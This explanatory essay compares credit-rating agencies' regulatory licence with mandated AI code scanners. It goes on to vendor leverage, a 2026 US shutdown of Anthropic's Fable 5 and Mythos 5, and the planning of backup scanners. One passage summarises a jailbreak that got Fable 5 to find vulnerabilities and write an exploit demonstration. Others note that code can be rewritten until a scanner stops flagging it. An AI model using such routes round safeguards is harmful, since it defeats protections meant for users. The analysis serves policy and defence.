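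Investors can also judge a bond's risk from its price. If a company's bonds yield 8% a year and US government bonds yield 6%, the gap of two percentage points is the credit spread. It mostly compensates investors for the risk that the company will not repay. A rating adds information only if it contains something the spread does not already reflect.

### How American rules came to require ratings

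After the crash of 1929, bank regulators began to write credit ratings into their rules. Frank Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) traces this history. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid, but required them to write down lower-rated bonds. In 1936 the Comptroller forbade national banks to buy speculative bonds and referred them to "recognized rating manuals". More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues failed the new test.

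The Missouri Bankers Association protested that nothing in the agencies' record justified giving them this role. The Comptroller replied that bank directors were still responsible for their investments and could not meet that duty just by looking up a rating.

The rules of the 1930s did not limit which agencies counted. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did so in the 1970s, in a rule on how much capital brokers must hold. Brokers had to value their securities below the market price, by a discount that depended only on ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The economist White (2009) told the Senate that this category dated from 1975 and that the SEC then became a barrier to new agencies. At the end of 2000 the only recognised agencies were Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

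Other regulators used the same category in their rules for banks, insurers and pension funds. By the late 1990s, Partnoy found more than 1,000 references to it in securities regulations and related documents alone.

### The regulatory licence

Partnoy argued that these rules changed what the agencies sold. Without such rules, an agency sells information, and investors stop paying attention if the information is poor. Once rules require a rating, the agency also sells permission to take part in a market, which he called a regulatory licence. The licence's value comes from the rules and does not depend on the rating's accuracy.

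Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million for a year, and the rules let most funds buy only investment-grade bonds. With that grade the company can borrow at 6%. Without it, fewer lenders can bid and the company has to pay 6.5%. The grade therefore saves it $500,000, even if every investor privately ignores the agency's opinion. If I is what the rating is worth as information and L is what it is worth as a licence, the issuer will buy it as long as:

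I + L > the agency's fee

If the agency's work deteriorates until I is zero, the issuer in this example will still pay any fee below $500,000.

Partnoy applies the argument to any field in which a regulator relies on a fixed set of private judges. In his example, a company grades meat and prospers only while shoppers trust it. The government then allows people to buy only meat that an approved grader has passed. The company can now approve meat bulked out with fat and filler, provided the government does not withdraw its approval, because it no longer depends on shoppers' trust.

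The history of ratings fits this account, since they became more common after the rules of the 1930s and again after those of the 1970s. In 1991 the SEC limited money market funds to holding 5% of their assets in second-tier short-term company debt, and a study that Partnoy cites found that the funds then cut their holdings of medium-grade debt. This shows that the rule affected what the funds held, but it does not show that the ratings were inaccurate.

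Defenders of the agencies reply that bonds with lower ratings do default more often. Partnoy answers that anyone who follows market prices and the news could produce grades that pass this test. But a new bond has no price history, and some bonds seldom trade, so investors may learn more from ratings than he allows. The regulatory licence argument holds even if ratings are informative, as long as L is large enough that issuers keep paying when accuracy falls.

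### The test of 2007 and 2008

Before the crisis, banks put thousands of home loans into a pool and sold the right to the borrowers' payments in slices. The lower slices took the first losses, so the top slice lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted. Agencies rated many top slices AAA, even when the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records.

The safety of the top slice depends heavily on whether borrowers default together. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top slice loses money if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss to the top slice is about 1 in 27,000.

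Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country. Each loan has a 32% chance of default if they do and a 2% chance if they do not. The average is still 5%, since 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. But the top slice now loses money about 10% of the time, because a national fall almost always causes more than 15 defaults. A model that gives too little weight to such a fall can estimate the average loan's risk correctly and still badly underestimate the risk to the top slice.

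Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that Moody's had given too little weight to a sharp national fall in house prices. It reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. Some of the downgraded securities still repaid their investors, but investors had bought them as among the safest assets available. Partnoy (2017) notes in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the commission called the three large agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

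A second rating would have offered investors limited protection, and little against a mistake that both agencies made. Partnoy's 1999 article cites a correlation of about 97% between S&P's and Moody's ratings. Two accurate agencies would also agree, so the correlation does not establish his conclusion that the ratings contained little valuable information.

Rules based on ratings can also make a correction more damaging. If a downgrade takes a bond below the grade a rule requires, every investor bound by that rule has a reason to sell it at once, and none of them can buy it. The price may then fall further than the new information justifies. The commission found that the downgrades of 2007 and 2008 "wreaked havoc across markets and firms", although fear would have led many investors to sell even without a rule.

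A law that let hospitals run only code approved by a certain scanner could have a similar effect. If the scanner stopped approving a popular library, every hospital that used the library would have to replace it at the same time, possibly before a substitute existed.

Moody's business recovered quickly. From July 2010, when Congress reformed the industry, to January 2017, its shares rose by about 355%, compared with 112% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In 2015 its operating profit was 42% of its revenue. Partnoy's theory predicts that demand for ratings will survive such a failure. Low interest rates may also have helped, since they encourage companies to issue more bonds.

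### Whether competition improved ratings

An obvious remedy for a lazy monopoly is a competitor, and Fitch's growth into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's let researchers test it. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) measured competition by Fitch's market share, which varied between industries and over time, and examined the ratings that the two older agencies gave.

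Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies' ratings were worse. They were higher, corresponded less closely to the yields investors demanded, and predicted defaults less well. The last two results matter because higher ratings alone could mean that the companies had become safer.

However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were going to rise anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries.

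Evidence on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. More competition therefore does not always lower standards, but these studies give little reason to expect it to raise them when the issuer chooses the agency.

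Ratings can become inflated even if every agency is honest. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed how in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their theory, an issuer can obtain several ratings and publish only the most favourable. Each agency is as likely to rate too low as too high, but the issuer hides the low ratings, and investors do not allow for this.

Suppose the agencies' errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one grade. A single rating is then correct on average, but the higher of two ratings is about 0.56 of a grade too high and the highest of three about 0.85, so adding another honest agency makes the inflation worse. For a simple bond, the standard deviation might be only a tenth of a grade, and the highest of three would be too high by less than a tenth. Issuers therefore gain most from shopping around when a security is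 complicated, because agencies disagree more about it.

### If publishers chose their scanner

Package authors who could choose any approved scanner would have a similar incentive. Attackers would look for a scanner that passes their malware, but honest authors' choices could also lower standards.

Suppose scanner A misses 2% of malware and blocks 1% of good packages, while scanner B misses 10% and blocks only 0.1%. An honest author knows her package is safe, so B's misses do not worry her, and B is one-tenth as likely to block it by mistake. If every author chose B rather than A, a registry that receives 30,000 packages a day, 300 of them malicious, would wrongly block about 30 good packages a day instead of 297, but it would let through 30 malicious ones instead of six.

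That choice would benefit authors and harm users. The vendor of scanner A would lose customers until it relaxed its standards. If users or the registry chose the scanner, they would have more reason than authors to care about what it misses.

Financial regulators have considered taking the choice of agency away from issuers. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists a report to Congress on assigned ratings from December 2012. In a paper on the Manhattan Institute's website, the economist Charles Calomiris suggests leaving that choice alone and linking agencies' fees to how well their ratings perform. A registry could similarly reduce a scanner vendor's pay when malware the scanner had missed later came to light. It would have to deduct money for false alarms too, or the vendor could protect its income by blocking anything doubtful.

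### The attempt to end reliance on ratings

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. Section 939A required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. The year before, White and Partnoy had both called for an end to regulatory reliance on ratings.

Bank regulators made the most progress. They told banks to investigate for themselves whether a borrower could repay, and to look harder at large or complicated investments. Banks may still consult ratings but must also consider other evidence. The SEC's rule for money market funds had required 97% of a fund's securities to have a top short-term rating. Under the revised rule, a fund's board must decide whether each security carries minimal credit risk, taking account of the issuer's finances, access to cash, ability to survive a crisis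 and competitive position.

Partnoy's 2017 article describes what the reform left in place:

- Congress did not amend every statute. Federal highway loans, for example, still required an investment-grade rating from two agencies.
- Regulators kept writing new rules that used ratings. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, adopted one that required a grade of at least BBB− in some cases.
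- Section 939A applied only to federal rules, not to state laws or international banking standards.
- Many investors kept using ratings by choice. In late 2015 CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, limited its approved agencies to Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

Partnoy calls this persistence "stickiness", because people who have built their procedures around a measure find it hard to stop using it. The last example also complicates his original theory, because if pension funds and private contracts require ratings without a legal obligation, some of the demand must come from habit, convenience or a belief that ratings are useful.

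Private requirements can be narrower than public ones. According to an opinion article in Open Banker, many investment funds' guidelines accept ratings from S&P or Moody's but not from smaller recognised agencies, and S&P owns an important bond index that excludes smaller agencies' ratings. Large companies could similarly exclude a small scanner vendor by naming only its bigger rivals in their contracts, even if the law treated all the vendors equally.

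Since the reform, insurers have become more dependent on private ratings, which agencies do not publish. State regulators use these ratings, like public ones, to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that private ratings accounted for 42% of the securities filings that the insurance regulators' national association reviewed in 2024 (8,229 of 19,443), up from 25% in 2023. Small and mid-sized agencies issued more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers used.

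These newer agencies may be more lenient. A study by American insurance regulators found that the smaller agencies' private ratings were higher on average, according to Financial Times articles collected in a document from ESMA (2026), the European securities regulator. Kroll, one of those agencies, disputes the findings.

The largest agencies have lost little market share overall. Their combined share of all ratings fell from 98.8% at the end of 2007 to 96.5% at the end of 2012, according to Carrier Management (2013). SEC staff (2025) found that they still had the most ratings outstanding at the end of 2023. According to SEC figures quoted by Egan-Jones, a smaller rival, S&P had 50% of 2.11 million ratings and Moody's had 31.7%.

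Smaller agencies have succeeded in some specialised markets. Bancroft (2026) reports in *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* that Kroll rated more mortgage securities than any other agency in 2025. Reform and competition have changed parts of the market without ending the dominance of S&P and Moody's.

### How closely a scanner resembles a rating agency

Rating agencies' best-known conflict of interest is that the companies they rate pay them. Today's code checks mostly avoid this problem because Anthropic provides OSS Scanner for free and authors who publish on npm do not choose the registry's scanner. The conflict would appear if a law required publishers to buy a scan from an approved vendor of their choice.

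Even a vendor paid by the registry might do worse work to save time or money. SEC staff found that one small rating agency had evaluated its analysts in a way that rewarded speed regardless of quality. A vendor that earned a fixed fee per scan could similarly increase its profit by using a smaller, cheaper model.

Mistakes in ratings can take years to discover, because a weak borrower may keep paying its debts until the economy weakens. Orange County, California, went bankrupt in December 1994, only months after S&P and Moody's had given some of its debt their highest short-term rating. Malware is often discovered sooner, although some has gone unnoticed for years, and vulnerabilities can stay hidden just as long. Researchers can therefore measure a malware scanner's accuracy faster than a rating agency's.

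Bond investors, however, can check ratings against market prices every day, an advantage that software users lack. The 2009 *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy* to the SEC described credit spreads as much faster and more accurate than ratings and recommended them as a substitute. No market price reflects the safety of a software package. Download counts measure popularity, but attackers often choose popular packages. If a regulator stopped relying on a failed scanner, it would have no equally convenient substitute.

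With both ratings and scans, the party being judged can design a product around the test. Partnoy describes an investment in a group of speculative bonds. If any one bond defaulted, the whole investment failed. S&P sensibly wanted at first to base its rating on the weakest bond, but the bankers quickly found ways around this and obtained a higher rating.

The bankers could add risk to such a deal without lowering its rating or lying about its contents. If a model judges home loans by the borrowers' credit scores and ignores whether anyone has verified their incomes, a bank can fill a pool with high-scoring borrowers whose incomes nobody has checked. An honest programmer could similarly rewrite a function until the scanner stopped flagging it, without fixing the flaw.

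Rating agencies have also been hard to hold liable. They argue in court that their ratings are opinions, protected as free speech by the American constitution. For decades, an SEC rule also exempted recognised agencies from a liability that other experts face when their work appears in bond sale documents. Congress removed that exemption in 2010, but Partnoy says the SEC then defeated the change in practice. S&P did pay $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle federal and state claims over its pre-crisis ratings.

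If courts accepted a clean scan as proof that a company had taken reasonable care, companies would want one for legal protection even if they doubted its accuracy. Similarly, Partnoy noted that manufacturers sought the safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American organisation that tests products, partly because it helped protect them from liability. No law requires any of today's AI code checks, but a court or insurer could give them a regulatory licence in this way without a new statute. The Comptroller's 1936 answer suggests a safeguard, keeping the company responsible for its software regardless of the scan result.

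### Naming a vendor or setting a standard

UL's history shows how a regulator can stop depending on named private judges. Insurance companies founded it in 1901, and its mark earned public trust before any regulation supported it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, later named UL and a second laboratory, Factory Mutual, in its rules, some of which accepted only these two. For example, a vehicle carrying explosives needed a fire extinguisher approved by one of them.

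In 1988 OSHA removed both names from 23 provisions. It replaced them where necessary with "nationally recognized testing laboratory", which it defined by four published requirements:

- The laboratory has the staff, equipment and procedures to test the product in question.
- It inspects factories and monitors the use of its mark.
- It is independent of the manufacturers and of the employers who must use approved products.
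- It produces unbiased reports and handles complaints fairly.

One trade group objected that the existing system worked well and that a change might confuse the public. UL did not object, and its representative told the hearing, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." OSHA recognised UL for five years, after which UL had to apply for renewal (OSHA, 1995). By July 1993 there were ten recognised laboratories, according to Partnoy.

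OSHA's new term, "nationally recognized testing laboratory", closely resembles the SEC's "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", but the results were different. OSHA told new laboratories how to qualify, whereas the SEC had left its term undefined. Product safety is also easier to test than creditworthiness. The laboratories test products against standards that industry groups, experts and consumers help to write, so a manufacturer gains less by looking for a lenient laboratory.

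A rule about code scanners could take any of three forms:

| | Name one vendor | Keep a list of recognised vendors | Set a measured standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a new vendor enters | Lawmakers change the rule | The regulator adds it | It passes the test |
| If a vendor's accuracy falls | It keeps its customers until the rule changes | It keeps them until the regulator acts | It loses approval at the next test |
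| Main danger | One fault affects everyone | Authors choose the most lenient vendor | Vendors train for the test |

A measured standard could require a scanner to miss no more than 2% of malware and block no more than 0.1% of good packages. Scanner B from the earlier example would then fail, however much authors liked it. Vendors would still be selling a regulatory licence, because authors would need an approved scan, but a vendor could sell it only while its scanner met the standard.

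Such a standard would be harder to maintain than OSHA's. A manufacturer that redesigns its extinguisher to pass a published fire test has probably made a better extinguisher, but a vendor could tune its scanner to detect the test malware without improving its detection of other malware. The regulator would therefore have to keep the samples secret. It would also have to test false alarms separately on unusual but legitimate packages, such as penetration-testing tools, since a scanner could block all of them and still meet an overall false-alarm limit of 0.1%.

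An accuracy test alone would not prevent a monoculture, because every vendor could pass it with the same underlying model. A registry that required two scanners could also limit the share of malware that both miss. If each scanner missed 2% and their misses were independent, they would both miss the same 0.04% of malware. By the joint-miss formula, a limit of 0.5% would allow a correlation of up to about 0.23 between their misses. It would reject two copies of the same model, which would miss the same 2%.

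A rule that names a vendor should at least have an expiry date. Partnoy points to research on temporary laws, which regulators must justify again before renewing. Expiry would not break companies' habits, as CalPERS's continued use of ratings shows, but lawmakers would have to compare the vendor with its rivals before renewing the rule.

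## Who holds power over a compulsory security model

A compulsory security scanner can give its vendor too much power even if it is accurate. The vendor, or a government that can give the vendor orders, could turn the scanner off, raise its price or change what it blocks, and users could not simply switch to another. This is leverage, the power a party gains by controlling something others cannot do without.

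### Measuring leverage

Leverage depends on how much harm customers suffer without the service, and on how much time and money they need to replace it. If h is the harm per day, T the number of days needed to switch and S the one-off cost of switching, a sudden loss of access costs the customer:

h·T + S

Suppose a registry loses $100,000 for each day without its scanner, through malware it lets in or releases it delays. If switching to another model takes 60 days and $500,000, a sudden cut-off would cost the registry $6.5 million, so it would be better off accepting any vendor demand that cost less. With 30 days' notice, it would be without a scanner for only 30 days, and the loss would fall to $3.5 million.

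A vendor could rarely extract the full amount, because if it cut off one customer, it would lose that customer's fees and frighten the others. A government that orders the vendor to cut off a customer loses no fees, so its threats may be more credible.

### What a vendor can change

Besides cutting off access, a vendor can change its price, its terms, what it treats as harmful and whom it tells first about unpatched flaws. Anthropic made all four kinds of decision in 2026, though not for a compulsory service.

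In June, Anthropic began charging $10 for every million tokens of input and $50 for every million of output on its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their predecessor, Mythos Preview, had cost more than twice as much. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A registry that used such a model to scan 30,000 packages a day, with 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens for each, would pay about $18,000 a day, or $6.6 million a year. Although the price fell in this case, a vendor has less reason to lower its prices when its customers cannot leave.

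With the new models, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose earlier agreements had promised no retention, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic wanted the data to study attempts to get around its safeguards. A company with secret source code could refuse these terms by staying on an older model, but not if a rule required the new one.

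Anthropic's filters determine which security requests its models will answer. After an update around the start of September, some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions in cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. The filters apply to requests rather than software packages, but the vendor of a compulsory scanner would make similar decisions about code. If the vendor became stricter about penetration-testing tools, their developers could lose users even if the tools hadn't changed.

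Early knowledge of flaws is valuable too. In spring 2026, European finance ministers and the European Central Bank learned that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks and governments use every day. The Next Web reported that no European institution could see the findings. After weeks of pressure, Anthropic let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest models for defensive work. Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed findings probably includes many real flaws that no maintainer has heard about, so the company's choice of whom to tell first matters.

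### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong filters against misuse. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer filters, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the security company Pentera, and GitHub and Amazon's cloud service suspended access the same day. By several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models rather than hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

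Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had by then received only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

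Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

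Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the result also had some outside support. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and said the prompts supported defensive work. The government's worry had some basis, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The dispute was over whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they didn't already have.

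Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the process, which it said should be transparent, fair, set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argued that no vendor can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. They asked the government to make AI rules through a democratic process with advice from industry and academia, and to enforce them openly with "appropriate time given to remediate" (Defense One, 2026).

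Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The settlement had several parts:

- Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.
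- It promised to give government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
- It agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity.
- The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

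The government thus gained influence over Fable's behavior as well as over access to it. It worked closely with Anthropic on the new filter, which changed what Fable would do for users worldwide.

### What security teams lost

Security teams were without Fable 5 for about 19 days. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

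Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout, so a team could move its work to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. SANS, which trains security professionals, thought that Anthropic's coding tool, with its reasoning setting turned up, came close to Fable's level. There appear to be no published figures on which substitutes teams chose or how many flaws they missed as a result.

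Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in one version of Firefox. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs in a previous version. The two searches may also have differed in effort, so the figures do not measure how much weaker Opus was, but they do suggest that a team forced back to an older model could find considerably fewer vulnerabilities.

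The disruption was probably small because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few teams had time to build it into essential work. Snyk's *The Government Just Banned an AI Model. An Engineer's Perspective* (2026) complains that the teams that had done so got no notice and no time to migrate. Programmers cannot keep a copy of a model that runs on the vendor's servers, as they can with a code library that its author deletes.

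A compulsory scanner built on Fable would have caused far more trouble. At npm's volume, about 570,000 packages would have arrived in 19 days. A registry that blocked unscanned packages (failed closed) would have held them all back, while one that let them through (failed open) would have admitted about 5,700 malicious ones, assuming a 1% rate.

### How a government acts through a vendor

The directive mentioned only foreign nationals, yet Americans lost access as well. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American that this was the administration's real goal. Whatever the motive, a government could disable a tool in every country where people used it by giving an order to one company.

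Buying from a second American vendor would have offered only partial protection, because two vendors under one government can become unavailable at the same time, even if their models miss completely different malware. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A registry that had planned to use the newest model from either company could have found both unavailable.

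Foreign users are in a weaker position, because they have little say in American policy. ENISA had only just negotiated access to Mythos 5 when the order came. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that such models are a great advance for defenders only if access stays reliable. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, feared that the shutdown would push customers towards Chinese suppliers, who would then control how those customers used AI. Customers who switched would depend on the Chinese government instead of the American one, unless they could run the new model on their own machines.

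### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had already learned how hard it can be to leave a single supplier. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for its classified work. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic constrained the government through its terms, refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who was alarmed at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

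In early March, the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using the company's products in defence work after a six-month phase-out. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled one designation unlawful and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

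On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November Morse thought the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

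Katsas described something Anthropic might do, but the worry applies to any model its vendor can update. A registry cannot rule out a quiet change from its contract alone, so it can only compare the model's verdicts over time or insist on a fixed version.

The designation was also narrower than a total ban on Claude. Government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Contractors could even write software for a national security system using Claude under a general licence, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But the Pentagon could forbid that use by other means. A software company might then have one customer that required a Claude scan and another that prohibited it.

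### Anthropic's pause on new releases

A vendor may also hold back a model without a government order. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Existing customers keep what they already have. But if attackers gained access to stronger models from elsewhere during the pause, a registry tied to Anthropic might have to wait for a matching upgrade.

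A vendor can also limit who can use a model. Mythos 5.2 is available to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If a registry used such a model as its scanner, attackers could not buy access and practise on it. But ordinary package authors could not check their own code with it before submitting, and would learn of a problem only when the registry blocked them.

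### Similar models and the work of switching

Anthropic's leverage would be small if another model could do the same job. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's best public model roughly tied Anthropic's on an index that combines many benchmarks. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind.

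SANS cites research from April 2026 that used a mid-tier open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in Google Chrome. The researchers surrounded the model with a team of AI agents built for the job, which made up for some of the model's weakness.

Claims that open models have caught up need some qualification. The AI Daily Brief describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 at finding bugs, but objects that the test did not show that GLM-5.2 could turn bugs into working attacks, as Mythos can. This objection matters less for a gatekeeper, which has to recognise dangerous code but does not have to exploit it.

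Equal ability still does not make two models interchangeable. The Pentagon's experience suggests how much of the work lies outside the model:

- Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*
- Recertifying systems after the change could take months, a contractor told Reuters in a report carried by Air Force Times (2026).
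- Replacing Claude across existing work could take up to 18 months, because teams have to rebuild connections and check again every system that depends on it, users told Capacity.

Some of these people disliked the order and may have exaggerated the difficulty. Military systems also need more approvals than most. But even a registry with simpler systems would have to adjust the new model's instructions, set its thresholds and review the exceptions the registry had made for particular packages.

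Package authors would notice the change too. Suppose the old and new scanners each block 1% of good packages, and their false alarms are independent. Of 29,700 good packages a day, each scanner would block 297, but both would block only about three of the same packages. After the switch, the new scanner would block about 294 good packages a day that the old one would have approved, even though the false alarm rate would still be 1%.

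Legal requirements can make switching even slower. If a statute names one model, T includes the time it takes to amend the statute. If thousands of contracts name it, every buyer has to agree to a substitute.

### Preparing a replacement

Customers can do some of this work in advance. Snyk's engineer recommends an abstraction layer, which is software that sends requests in a common format so that a company can change models without rewriting everything else. Vidoc Security tells companies to check that they can send the same scan to more than one provider, and that they control how findings are validated and ranked. Both companies sell security products, but the advice is sound. A portable interface removes part of the engineering work, but customers still need to test whether the second model blocks too many packages.

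A second supplier needs regular testing. A registry could send it a random 1% of new packages each day, along with known malware, and compare its verdicts with those of the main scanner. The registry would also need a contract guaranteeing that the supplier had enough capacity to take over, since the failed vendor's other customers might all want the same substitute on the same day.

In the earlier example, a sudden cut-off cost the registry $6.5 million. A tested standby that let the registry switch in one day for $50,000 would reduce the loss to $150,000. If the standby cost $300,000 a year, it would pay for itself if the chance of a sudden cut-off were above about 5% a year. A small registry with less to lose might reasonably decide against it.

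The second supplier must also stay available when the first is removed, whatever the cause. Fable 5 was sold through Amazon, Google and GitHub as well as by Anthropic, but it disappeared from GitHub and Amazon on the day Anthropic switched it off, so a contract with a different reseller would not have helped. Another American vendor may be enough to protect against a technical fault, but protection from an American order requires a vendor outside the country or a model that runs locally.

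No vendor can remotely switch off an open-weight model once a registry has downloaded it. A government could still forbid its use, but the registry would have a working copy during any legal dispute. The main drawback is that attackers can download the same model and test their malware on it in private. The registry could make this harder by training its copy further on secret samples.

A weaker local scanner may be good enough for emergencies. Suppose it misses 5% of malware and the usual scanner misses 2%. Over the 19 days of the Fable shutdown, the local scanner would have let through about 285 of the 5,700 malicious packages in the earlier example, and the usual scanner about 114. A registry that had no scanner and failed open would have let through all 5,700.

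### Notice and appeal

A contract can require a vendor to give notice, for example 90 days, before it withdraws a model, raises the price or changes what it blocks. Such a clause would cover most business decisions, but it would not have covered the June directive, because a company cannot promise to ignore its government's orders.

Only the law can limit those orders. It could require the government to give reasons and advance notice unless the danger was immediate, and to let defenders keep access in the meantime. The Commerce Department did not restore Mythos 5 to trusted defenders until two weeks after the order. But if a jailbreak really did give attackers a new ability, advance notice would also give them more time to use it.

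Appeals may be decided too late to help users. Anthropic was still contesting the Pentagon's March designation in November, long after a customer would have had to find another scanner. Quick temporary relief would therefore matter more to a registry than a final ruling.

Voluntary promises have the same weakness as contracts. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter from August which says that AI companies should give defenders their most capable response models during major incidents. A company that promised to do this could not keep its promise if an export order forbade it.

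Package authors need a separate right of appeal, because the vendor may have no contract with them. The registry is the natural body to hear appeals, provided that it can overrule the scanner. The registry could also enforce its terms on vendors if it could credibly threaten to remove them, as browser makers can with certificate authorities.

### Financial rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators in the EU have begun to supervise some technology suppliers directly because so many banks depend on them, and Britain has rules that allow its regulators to do the same. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to consider whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and to keep exit plans for services that support critical functions. Their contracts for those services must require the supplier to keep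 working through a transition period while the customer moves elsewhere.

DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisors designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They can inspect it and recommend changes. If it refuses to cooperate with an investigation, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. In November 2025 they published their first list of critical suppliers. The 19 companies on it included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore relies on both Amazon, which was on the list, and Anthropic, which was not.

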